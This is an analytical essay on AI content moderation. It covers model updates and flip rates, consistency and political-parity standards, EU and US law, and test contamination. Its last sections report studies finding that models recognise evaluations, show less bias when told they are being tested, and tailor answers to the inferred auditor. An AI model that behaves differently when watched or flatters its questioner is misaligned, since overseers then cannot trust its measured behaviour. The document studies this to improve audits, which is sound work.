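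*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-tested nine hate speech detectors, with more reassuring results. The detectors performed broadly as they had in an earlier study, despite changes in newer versions, and OpenAI's current moderation model was slightly more robust than its predecessor. However, a detector's average performance can stay the same while its verdicts on individual posts change.

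A project called AI Watchman comes closest to continuous monitoring of political content. Dai, Lurie and colleagues kept asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and counted refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20%, though OpenAI had not announced a policy change on abortion.

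Each of these topics had only about ten pages, so the rise on abortion amounted to two pages. Dai and colleagues also found that testing each page only once could mislead. GPT-4.1 had repeated a page on anti-abortion movements in the regular test, but it refused to do so in 75 of 100 later attempts. OpenAI's separate moderation service changed only when OpenAI released a public update. None of these systems had a platform's policy to apply, and refusing to repeat a page is different from judging a user's post.

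### One name, several systems

A model can also behave differently depending on how people reach it. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways, through the public website and through the API, the connection that lets developers' software use the model. They then compared each pair of answers to see which was more restricted, for example by refusing, evading the question or adding warnings. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge found one answer more restricted than the other:

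| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges found the website more restrictive, but they disagreed widely about how often. The gaps the human judges found were small enough to be chance. The researchers also sent their introductory instruction as a system prompt through the API but had to put it in the user's message on the website, which may explain some of the results. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, which is stronger evidence that the two routes differed in some way.

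Where a model runs and where requests come from can also affect its answers. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found that DeepSeek gave evasive or partial answers 15.2% more often when they ran it on their own computers than when they used the company's API. This increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 API answers were evasive or partial, about 23 in 100 local ones would be. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted its answers to German political statements about 74% more often, also in relative terms, when the requests came from India than when they came from Brazil.

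Both studies measure how models moderate their own answers, so they don't show that the same models would judge users' posts differently when accessed another way. They do show that a name like "GPT-5" or "DeepSeek" doesn't fully identify a system. A platform would normally use an API or its own copy of a model, so an auditor who pastes posts into a public chatbot isn't necessarily testing the moderator that the platform runs under the same model name.

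### An update that makes things better and worse

Even an update that improves a model can be hard on some users. Suppose a platform replaces a model that is right 85% of the time with one that is right 88% of the time, and the policy stays the same. The new model corrects 6% of all verdicts and gets another 3% newly wrong. In a million decisions, the results would be:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
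|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 820,000 | 30,000 |
| Old model wrong | 60,000 | 90,000 |

The platform can truthfully announce 30,000 fewer mistakes. But if each decision concerns a different user, 30,000 users get a worse answer than they would have had the week before under the same rule. With only two possible verdicts, 90,000 decisions change in all. This 9% flip rate can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone.

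As with Meta's 13% figure, the overall gain could also hide a loss on political posts. If 50,000 of the million decisions concern political posts, and the update corrects 5,000 of those decisions but makes 10,000 correct ones wrong, accuracy on political posts falls by 10 percentage points. Even where people dispute the right verdicts, the platform can check whether most changed verdicts went from "allowed" to "removed" and whether the changes affected one political side more than the other.

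### Pinned versions, open weights and regression tests

The simplest remedy is pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a hosted model instead of whichever one the developer currently offers under a general name. Pinning prevents silent replacement and lets the platform choose when to switch, at least until the developer retires the old version. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that older hosted models can be difficult to recover, even for researchers who recorded which version they used. Pinning also doesn't necessarily stop the developer from changing the filters around a model. It preserves the model's mistakes, and the model's training data becomes increasingly out of date as new slogans, candidates and slurs appear.

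If a platform keeps its own copy of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, no vendor can retire it. The platform can run the same version for years and later reproduce a disputed verdict, provided it also keeps the software and settings. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend open models for research partly for this reason. However, the platform has to pay for computing equipment and staff, and may have to accept a less capable model. Users who want to evade the rules can also download the model and test their posts on it.

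Neither approach helps a platform decide whether to adopt a new version. For that it needs a regression test, in which it runs a fixed set of posts through the old and new versions and compares the verdicts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, defines drift in these terms:

drift = Pr(old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome)

This is the flip rate when only the model version changes. A high rate isn't necessarily a failure, because some changes may be corrections, but the platform can use the changed decisions to identify posts that people should examine. *RADE* also recommends testing on fresh material, since a fixed set gradually stops resembling what users write. The measure misses changes in reasoning that leave the outcome the same, such as removing a post first as hate speech and later as harassment.

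A random sample of posts would be a weak regression test for political speech. In the hypothetical update, a sample of 1,000 posts would include about 30 with newly wrong verdicts, and only about ten of those would be political. The platform would need to add many more contested posts and report their results separately. It should also run the old version twice as a baseline and keep the test posts out of the developer's training data.

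If the new version is simply stricter, the platform may be able to adjust its threshold. Guo tested a similar correction by accepting the top 30% of papers in each version's own ranking. The two Opus versions then made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their original ratings. Random selections of that size would also agree on about 32. A fixed quota would be risky for moderation because a platform that always removed the same share of posts would miss many hateful ones if their number doubled during an election campaign. The platform should instead set the new threshold using posts with known labels. *Case as Judge* avoids the problem differently because its verdicts come from stored precedents and the platform keeps the models that measure similarity fixed when it changes its policy.

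The three remedies work best together. A regression test shows what an update would change, and pinning or open weights let the platform keep the old model while people examine the results. Without pinning or open weights, the platform may discover the changes only after they have affected users. Outsiders can't run such a test on a platform's private system, and they can't find out later how it would have classified a post. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, therefore argue for putting the same questions to publicly available models every day or week and keeping the answers.

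Defenders of AI moderation can reply that human teams change too. Reviewers leave and are replaced, and platforms rewrite their policies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that the same person would probably label some texts differently a year later. They also object that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared several models with a single pool of human coders, when a fair comparison would use several pools. Human moderation may therefore drift more than that study suggests.

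The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands that verdicts never change, but staff turnover and model updates differ in their effects. Turnover usually changes a team gradually, and new reviewers are unlikely to all err in the same direction, whereas a model update can make every decision stricter overnight. Platforms can also announce a policy change and let users read it, while a change of model may not appear in the published rules. However, a platform can test a new model on past posts before any user is affected, which it can't do with moderators it hasn't yet hired.

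## What standard of consistency to require

A platform that knows its model's flip rate still has to decide how much variation to accept and whose verdicts the model should match. It could require the model to match its working moderators or the people who wrote the policy, or to vary no more than trained humans do. It could require the model to treat like cases alike, or to remove equal shares of posts from each political side. Or it could set no required rate of agreement and instead promise users reasons for its decisions and a fair appeal. Some of these standards conflict, and the best choice depends on how the platform uses the verdicts.

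### Matching people

The argument for requiring a model to match working moderators is continuity. Users have learned from past decisions what a platform tolerates, so replacing its reviewers with a model shouldn't change what they can say. The standard is also easy to apply because the platform already has records of those decisions. But it treats the moderators' habits, including any partisan ones, as correct. Facebook didn't assume its moderators' first decisions were right and had a separate panel of three reviewers check them, according to *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), a legal article on how to evaluate these systems.

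The people who wrote a rule know better than its enforcers what they meant by it. Requiring a model to match the writers' judgments also lets a platform correct moderators who have drifted from the policy. On contested posts, though, the writers may never have formed an intention, because general words leave some cases unsettled. Users also have only the published text to follow, so if the writers privately meant "exclusion" to cover visa bans, a model that matches their judgments will enforce a rule that users could not have read.

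Requiring a model to vary no more than trained humans do avoids demanding a single right answer, a standard that no human institution meets either. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024. *Content Moderation by LLM* counts dissents in 26 of them and five-to-four splits in seven, although the justices had months to consider each case.

This standard still lacks a baseline, the rate at which trained moderators with different politics disagree. It also doesn't measure whether the disagreements favor one party. If ten moderators each misjudge 10% of posts, their mistakes may hurt both parties about equally. A model that misjudges 10% of posts, always against the same party, is no less consistent than the moderators but much less fair.

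### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Like-case parity is attractive mainly because people can support it even when they disagree about the right verdict, and because a platform can check it with matched pairs. But parity is only a minimum, since a model that removed every political post would achieve it. It also requires someone to decide which cases are alike.

Equal outcomes would mean removing about the same share of posts from each political side. Outsiders could check this from published counts, without trusting the platform's account of how its model works. In an election, a side that loses twice as many posts is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. The counts can also point to a slanted rule, which matched pairs can't do because they only test whether the rule is applied consistently.

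Equal treatment and equal outcomes conflict whenever one side breaks the rule more often. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts. The base rate is 10% in group A and 5% in group B. The model catches 80% of violations in both groups (its true positive rate, or recall) and wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 500 |
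| Violations flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 180 | 190 |
| All posts flagged | 980 (9.8%) | 590 (5.9%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 32% |

The model has the same error rates for both groups, yet it flags group A's posts far more often. To match group A's 980 flags in group B while still catching 80% of group B's violations, the platform would have to flag 580 permitted posts instead of 190. To reduce group A's flags to 590 without changing its false positive rate, the model could catch only 41% of that group's violations. Either change would require different thresholds for the two groups, so two users could write the same words and get different verdicts.

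A better model would not remove the conflict, because even a perfect one would flag 10% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's, a wider gap than the imperfect model produces. Group B could also complain about the imperfect model, because a flag on one of its posts is more likely to be wrong than a flag on one of group A's.

*Content Moderation by LLM* proposes looking at how errors are distributed. By this standard, even a system that was right 99.99% of the time would be worrying if its few errors fell mostly on one minority. This is a sensible middle position, but it requires correct labels, which contested posts lack. Matched pairs can't replace those labels either, because if one party's supporters break the rule in slang that the model doesn't recognize, the model will miss more of their violations even if party names have no effect on its decisions.

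### Who defines the violation

Suspensions from Twitter show why unequal outcomes are hard to interpret. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, analysed 9,000 politically active users during the 2020 US presidential election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times more likely to be suspended than Biden supporters, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Trump supporters also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. Data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023 showed similar patterns of sharing. Mosleh and colleagues argue that a politically neutral policy against misinformation could therefore lead to more sanctions for conservatives.

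MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) concludes that "an asymmetry in sanctions is not evidence of biased policies". A safer conclusion is that the asymmetry is not enough evidence by itself. Users' behaviour could explain it, as the study suggests, but biased enforcement could also have contributed.

The obvious objection is that the base rate depends on who defines the violation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected the word "misinformation" to raise doubts among its readers. If the people who rate news sites lean left, their politics may make conservatives appear to break the rule more often. Mosleh and colleagues partly answered this by also using ratings from politically balanced groups and from Republicans alone. Conservatives still shared more links to sites that these raters distrusted.

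Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, went further by leaving the definition to users of X (formerly Twitter). In X's Community Notes programme, users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and others vote on whether each note is helpful. An algorithm accepts a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the 19,569 accepted notes in the study, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans didn't seem to be posting more, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample.

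The researchers had to infer users' parties, and the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when they used only one method of inference. Users also choose which posts to write notes about, so the ratio isn't a comparison of base rates. Still, the study makes it hard to blame the whole difference on biased fact-checkers. It is less relevant to a rule like the one against calls for exclusion. Misinformation is only one kind of violation, and an algorithm that requires agreement across political lines will tend to miss posts on which the two sides disagree.

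The objection also applies to the choice of rules. Suppose the platform in the table adds a ban on comparing opponents to Nazis, which group B does more often, and the base rate rises to 11% in both groups. With the same error rates, the model now flags 10.6% of each group's posts. The outcomes are now equal, although neither the model nor the users changed. A gap in outcomes is therefore more useful as a warning than as a test. It gives a platform a reason to test the model on matched pairs, and to explain why it bans one side's typical abuse and permits the other's.

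### Reasons and participation

*Content Moderation by LLM* rejects agreement as the main goal. A search in August 2024 found 1,220 papers on language models and content moderation, 844 of which mentioned accuracy. The article calls this focus on accuracy misleading. Accuracy requires an agreed right answer, but reasonable people will keep disagreeing about moral and political questions. A global platform that enforced one answer perfectly would impose a single set of values on users from many cultures.

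Platforms also restrict speech without the constitutional authority or democratic approval that a government can claim. They therefore have to earn legitimacy, which means giving users good grounds to accept their power even when a decision goes against them. According to the article, how they earn it depends on whether a case is easy or hard.

Easy cases have clear answers, and users want them resolved correctly and quickly. The article judges moderation of these cases by its accuracy, speed and transparency. Accuracy includes a fair distribution of errors, and transparency may require only a short notice naming the post and the rule it broke. An efficient public office works the same way, managing error rates at a reasonable cost without holding a hearing for everyone.

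In hard cases, the platform has to act more like a court and justify its decision with an explanation that deals with the facts, the rule, the context and the user's concerns. It also has to notify users, hear their comments and allow an appeal. If it removed "Send them all back" from a thread about failed asylum claims, it would have to explain why it read the post as an attack on a nationality, and the user could argue that the post was about legal status. Another platform with the same policy could keep the post up, and both decisions could be legitimate.

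The article proposes that human experts decide the hard cases, while language models can separate those from the easy ones, draft explanations, supply background and collect users' comments. It expresses doubt that models should take over even the easy cases, because they are slower and more expensive than older classifiers. Meta's handover suggests that this doubt is out of date. The evidence that experts judge better than models, which came from OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4, is also out of date. The main argument still holds, because even a much better model can't be accurate about a question that has no agreed answer.

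Reasons are a weaker safeguard than the article assumes. It does acknowledge that a model's explanation can be convincing but misleading, a risk also raised in the audit of reclaimed slurs. A platform could therefore give convincing reasons for inconsistent decisions. Reasons limit a platform only if it has to follow them in later cases. If it removes "Send them all back" because the phrase sets no limit on who "them" covers, it should also remove the next unlimited demand, whichever group it targets. So the legitimacy view still depends on treating like cases alike.

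### Sorting easy cases from hard ones

The legitimacy view also depends on someone noticing that a case is hard. *Content Moderation by LLM* lists four signs: complicated facts or context, a vague rule, a rule whose wording defeats its purpose, and several rules that conflict. "Send them all back" has at least two of these signs, since the context is missing and both a ban and a permission could apply. The article describes the line between easy and hard cases as fluid, and suggests that platforms treat more cases as hard during elections and other crises.

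It also suggests ways to use a model for the sorting. A human and a model could judge the same post and treat it as hard if they disagree, or the platform could pick out the model's low-confidence verdicts. Comparing judgements requires a person to review every post the platform screens. It also misses mistakes that the human and the model share, which are likely if the model learned from the same moderators. Using the model's confidence takes less human work but is unreliable, as the tests by Casanova and colleagues showed.

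The most worrying mistakes occur when the model confidently treats a hard case as easy. The user then gets a one-line notice when the platform owed them a reasoned explanation. Sorting cases into easy and hard can also be partisan, if the model treats one party's borderline posts as plain violations but sends the other party's to experts, even though the written rules are the same for both. A platform should therefore test both the sorting and the verdicts with matched pairs.

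Users can help separate hard cases from easy ones if the platform treats every appealed case as potentially hard. But many users don't know how to appeal, and an organised campaign can file appeals more easily than a lone supporter. The platform could compensate by having experts review a random sample of unappealed cases that the model classified as easy. Appeals and random checks together seem a better safeguard than the model's own confidence, because neither relies on the model to detect its own mistakes.

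### The human-rights version

*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the civil-liberties organisation European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, starts from the rights of each user. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles people whose rights have been violated to an effective remedy. The treaty binds states, but United Nations guiding principles also call on companies to respect human rights and handle complaints. On this view, a platform owes a remedy to any user it has wrongly silenced, even if the case looked easy and the platform's average error rate is low.

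In *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Wisniak said that models could sort appeals but should not decide them, because an automated system reviewing its own decisions could keep confirming the same mistake. She also wants people to make the final decision on removals, and wants the law to require human oversight, published accuracy rates, notice to users and human-rights assessments before a platform deploys a model. She found models most promising before a user posts, when they could suggest gentler wording, and after a decision, when they could explain how to appeal.

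The report also argues against too much consistency. Many platforms build on the same few models, so one model's bias can spread across them. A user wrongly silenced on one site can usually go to another, but not if every site relies on the same mistaken judgement. Wisniak recommends that platforms use several models. That would make them less dependent on one developer, but it could also make each platform's verdicts less consistent unless the platform had a fixed way to combine the models' answers.

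Renting a model also makes it unclear whether the platform or the model's developer should answer a complaint. The platform is the better choice, since it chose the model and wrote the policy, and the user has no relationship with the developer.

The report makes a stronger case about what platforms owe their users than about how often models fail them. Wisniak told Hendrix that much of her work involved imagining possible harms and then asking engineers and others whether those harms were plausible. Having people decide every removal would be very expensive on a large platform, and people make mistakes too. It would be more modest to ask that people decide contested appeals.

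The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made similar demands in 2020, arguing that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) concede in the title of their article, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it won't be temporary.

### What the law asks

No law described here sets a required rate of agreement. Article 14(4) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online services to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. One compliance guide, *DSA*, lists this duty under "Enforcement Consistency", a phrase the article doesn't use. Of these requirements, objectivity is the closest to treating like cases alike. Proportionality concerns whether the penalty was too severe for the violation, which a flip rate doesn't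 measure.

The Act is more specific about procedure. Platforms must give users reasons for a restriction and disclose any automated decision-making. Users can complain, and all but the smallest platforms must have qualified staff supervise the decision on a complaint rather than leave it entirely to software. Platforms must also report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. European law is therefore closest to the standard of reasons and appeal. It sets no limit on how many matched pairs a model can treat unequally before the platform has failed to be objective.

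American law gives platforms much more freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a Florida law that required large platforms to apply their removal standards consistently, and a Texas law that barred them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. It sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it uses its own content rules to decide what appears in a feed, and that a state can't override those choices to get a better balance of opinions. A law requiring equal outcomes for both parties would therefore probably fail, and one requiring platforms to treat like cases alike would face a similar challenge.

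Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether this protection would still apply if a platform's owners left it to a language model to decide what was hateful. A platform that uses policy-as-prompt can reply that people wrote the rules. That reply is least convincing for contested posts, where the rules may leave the choice to the model's training.

The government can still punish a company for misleading consumers. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed applying the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it enforces, to ideological distortion by AI systems. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the proposal's central claim, that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs. A company that secretly steers its system towards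 an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them. It could avoid deceiving them by clearly disclosing the goal, according to an FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC also says in the proposal that federal law may override state laws that require such steering, and the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as an example.

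The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy targets deliberate choices in training or configuration, so ordinary errors fall outside it, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that any perceived ideological bias could prompt an inquiry, and that firms that adapt and deploy another company's model would also be at risk.

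The theory could cover a platform with an AI moderator, but the fit is awkward because the theory concerns consumers who ask a system for an answer, and a user whose post is removed didn't ask for one. It would fit best if a platform advertised neutral moderation while secretly instructing its model to treat one party more leniently. It presumably wouldn't cover an unintended partisan gap.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) isn't in force. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August the official record still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that this status further reduces the statement's weight in enforcement.

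EFF (2026), in a joint comment with two other groups, objected that a language model, like a search engine, has no single correct output against which to judge its accuracy. The objection is weaker for moderation, where a policy settles the clear cases, but it applies to contested cases. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt), complains that the FTC identified no deceived consumer and ignored relevant Supreme Court rulings, including *Moody*.

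### Triage, automatic removal and appeals

Platforms can set different standards for different uses. In triage, a model only decides which posts a person will look at, so it only needs to match working moderators. Missing violations matters more here than flagging too many posts, because a person can still let a permitted post through. But even at this stage, the model has to treat the political sides alike. Suppose two parties' supporters break a rule equally often, and the model sends reviewers 60% of one side's violations and 30% of the other's. Even reviewers who judge every post fairly will remove twice as many posts from the first side.

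Automatic removal needs a stricter standard because nobody checks the post first. The model should match the people who wrote the policy on cases they consider settled, and its verdict shouldn't depend on the policy's phrasing or the party involved. If the policy's writers disagree about a type of post, the model has nothing to match, so the platform should send those posts to a person. The platform could also borrow from Community Notes and automate only the kinds of removal that raters from opposing sides support. Some harmful posts would then stay up longer, which a platform might accept for insults but not for threats of violence. Before replacing trained reviewers, it is also useful to check whether the model varies less than they do, but lower variation can't justify removing a particular post.

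How often reviewers agree with the model is a poor measure of quality on appeal. If reviewers uphold 99% of a model's removals, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving whatever it decided. Users who appeal need a reviewer who is free to reverse the decision and who responds to their argument soon enough for the response to matter. During an election, that may mean within hours, as Meta promised the Brazilian court. A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. When a reviewer restores "Send them all back" because it referred to failed asylum claims, the platform can have the model find similar posts it removed and send those to the reviewer too.

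## How to measure consistency on material the model has not seen

A consistency test can give misleading results if the test material was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Using new posts isn't enough, because the model may also have memorised the policy or may detect that it is being tested.

### What a model may already know

Many public hate-speech datasets consist of old, labeled social media posts. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of models trained on such data, distinguishes between having seen the posts and having seen them with their labels. Most of its datasets came from public sites such as Twitter, so the models had very probably trained on the posts. It is harder to establish whether they had also trained on the labels.

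Exposure to labels is a more serious problem than exposure to text alone. Seeing "Send them all back" thousands of times teaches a model a common phrase, but seeing it labelled "hateful" may lead the model to repeat that label under a policy that permits the post. Casanova and colleagues found no sign that memorising the text alone improves accuracy. They gave each model the first 40% of a post and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. Within a dataset, closer matches had a slight negative correlation with accuracy (between −0.15 and −0.19). The experiment didn't test whether the models had memorised labels.

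*HateModerate* (2023), an early test of hate-speech detectors against moderation policies, left out examples that might have been in the detectors' training data. But OpenAI and Google had not released their training sets, so nobody could properly check whether their systems had seen the remaining examples. Any current model could have trained on the sentences that were new in 2023, and on the public Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues used, which end in November 2022.

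Meta also publishes its rules, and the Oversight Board publishes its rulings with a description of each post, so a model may apply a rule it memorised instead of the one in the prompt. In *LPG*, Li and colleagues warn that models that reason freely tend to skim the supplied policy and rely on what they learned about safety in training. Nobody appears to have measured how often memorised rulings override the supplied policy in moderation.

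A platform could test for memorisation with the German post about "gang rape specialists", which the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove. It would give the model a policy with the opposite default, under which unqualified statements about immigrants stay up, then submit the original post and a new one with the same structure. If the model allows the new post but removes the original, it has probably memorised the ruling. If it removes both, it has more likely misapplied the policy.

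### How common contamination is

The best evidence on whether models have already seen test material comes from those whose developers publish their training data, but it concerns coding and reasoning tests. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, covering all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the much larger collection used first. It looked for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test item in different words. It found at least one for 76% of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. At least 49.5% of a logic test also appeared in the data word for word, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

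The researchers then trained models on reworded versions of half of a reasoning test. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half they had held back. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in real training data are duplicates. When they included duplicates at that rate, scores on the held-back half still rose by 10 or 11 points. A platform therefore can't prevent inflated scores on a public test by keeping half of it private.

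*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports less overlap. In nine of twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of the items had an exact match in samples from four training collections. The figure is lower largely because the search counted only identical runs of 13 words. It would also miss the many social media posts that are shorter than that, such as "Send them all back".

Semantic duplicates are less clearly a problem in moderation than in programming, because a moderation model is supposed to learn from one insult how to recognise another. They become a problem when the model also learns how a different platform ruled on such posts. A test therefore has to measure whether the model recognises a type of post separately from whether it applies the supplied rule to it.

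### Why detectors can't certify a clean test

Several tools are designed to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular dataset. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, while random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right.

The most successful tool compares how well the model predicts the suspect texts with how well it predicts similar texts that it has never processed. If the two sets differ in style or difficulty, that difference can produce a false sign of contamination. The tool gave false positives for parts of two well-known tests. An audit of political posts would have the same problem, because posts from 2022 and 2026 discuss different people and events. The second tool needed more text than a typical test contains,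 and the third rarely distinguished the part of a dataset used in training from the part held back. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that disclosure of training data remains the most reliable evidence.

A negative result can also mean only that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of posts needed for an 80% chance of detecting contamination at the 5% level:

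posts needed = (2.49 / (c × s))²

Here c is the share of posts that were in the training data, and s is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen posts, in standard deviations. If s is 0.5, an auditor needs about 100 posts to detect contamination of half the set, but nearly 2,500 to detect contamination of a tenth. With 300 posts, the number in the audit of reclaimed slurs, the auditor would have a good chance of detecting contamination only if it reached about 29%. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when it gives small sample sizes, and recommend simulating the planned audit instead.

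*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that no detection method covers every type of contamination or can certify that a test will stay clean. It advises auditors to record how long the test had been public before the model's training cut-off. This interval is easier to verify than most detectors' results.

### Tests that models recognise

A model can also respond to the fact that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. The researchers prompted the models to look for tests, so these figures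 don't measure how often models notice a test unprompted or act on it.

*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, shows why it matters whether a model recognises a test. When the researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, measured bias fell sharply in almost all the models tested. Without that sentence, most models had shown little sign of suspecting a test, which suggests that the original measurements were sound. But a test of political bias may understate the problem if the model recognises it as a test.

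In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that political bias audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to the person they infer is asking. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center survey questions. They then repeated part of the experiment with the same questions and answer options, but added an introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They collected 30,990 responses in all.

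For the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, they compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The table gives the range across the six models:

| Who appeared to be asking | Share of questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

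The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. It moved the models' answers about eight times as far as the progressive introduction did, measured by their distance from the answers of each party's supporters.

Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that models already assume a left-leaning questioner. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted on 30 highly partisan questions. When the questioner wasn't introduced, the models guessed the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive questioner and 19% for a conservative one. An introduction from a neutral academic barely changed the models' own answers.

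Another possible explanation is that a model reads "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The asymmetry also partly reflects the starting point, since a share of 77% can rise by only 23 points but fall by 77. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which they think a pure instruction effect would not produce. This evidence is weak because it comes from six models and the starting position is part of both quantities in the correlation. The models also still leaned left when the questioner was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". The study therefore shows that a single score depends on who appears to be asking, but not that the lean is an artefact.

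The models in this study gave opinions, whereas a moderation model applies a policy to someone else's post. Still, a bare request to judge "Labour voters are vermin", followed by one to judge the same sentence about Conservatives, looks much more like a researcher's test than a platform's ordinary work. A model could treat the two parties equally in such a test but less equally in use. Testers should therefore use the platform's full prompt, submit the two posts separately and mix them with ordinary ones. They should also repeat some pairs with a sentence saying that the request comes from a researcher, or from a platform with mostly conservative or mostly progressive users. If this changes the difference in how the model treats the two parties, the platform should report by how much.

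### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written after the training cut-off | Memorised posts and labels | Needs new labels for each new model |
| Private sets, replaced regularly | Training on the test | Outsiders can't check the posts |
| Newly invented policies | Memorised rules | May not resemble the platform's real rules |
| Reversed rules | Memorised verdicts passing as correct ones | The model may treat the reversal as a mistake |
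| Generated matched pairs | Reuse of old pairs | Can be artificial and easy to recognise |
| Samples of live traffic | Unrealistic material | Few violations, so labelling is expensive |

Testing on posts from after the model's training cut-off is the most direct protection against memorised labels. These posts also contain names and slogans the model hasn't learned, which makes the test harder, but moderation during an election involves the same difficulty. The protection ends when the platform adopts a model with a later cut-off. It can end sooner if the platform sends the posts to a hosted model whose developer may train on customers' data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists exposure after deployment as one way contamination occurs.

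An invented policy can be a small variation on a real one. Suppose a rule allows calls to remove people from the country only if the post names a date. "Send them all back" then breaks the rule, but "Send them all back by June" doesn't. No real platform is likely to have this rule, so correct verdicts on both posts would be good evidence that the model used the supplied text. They would be weaker evidence that the model can apply a real rule written in general terms.

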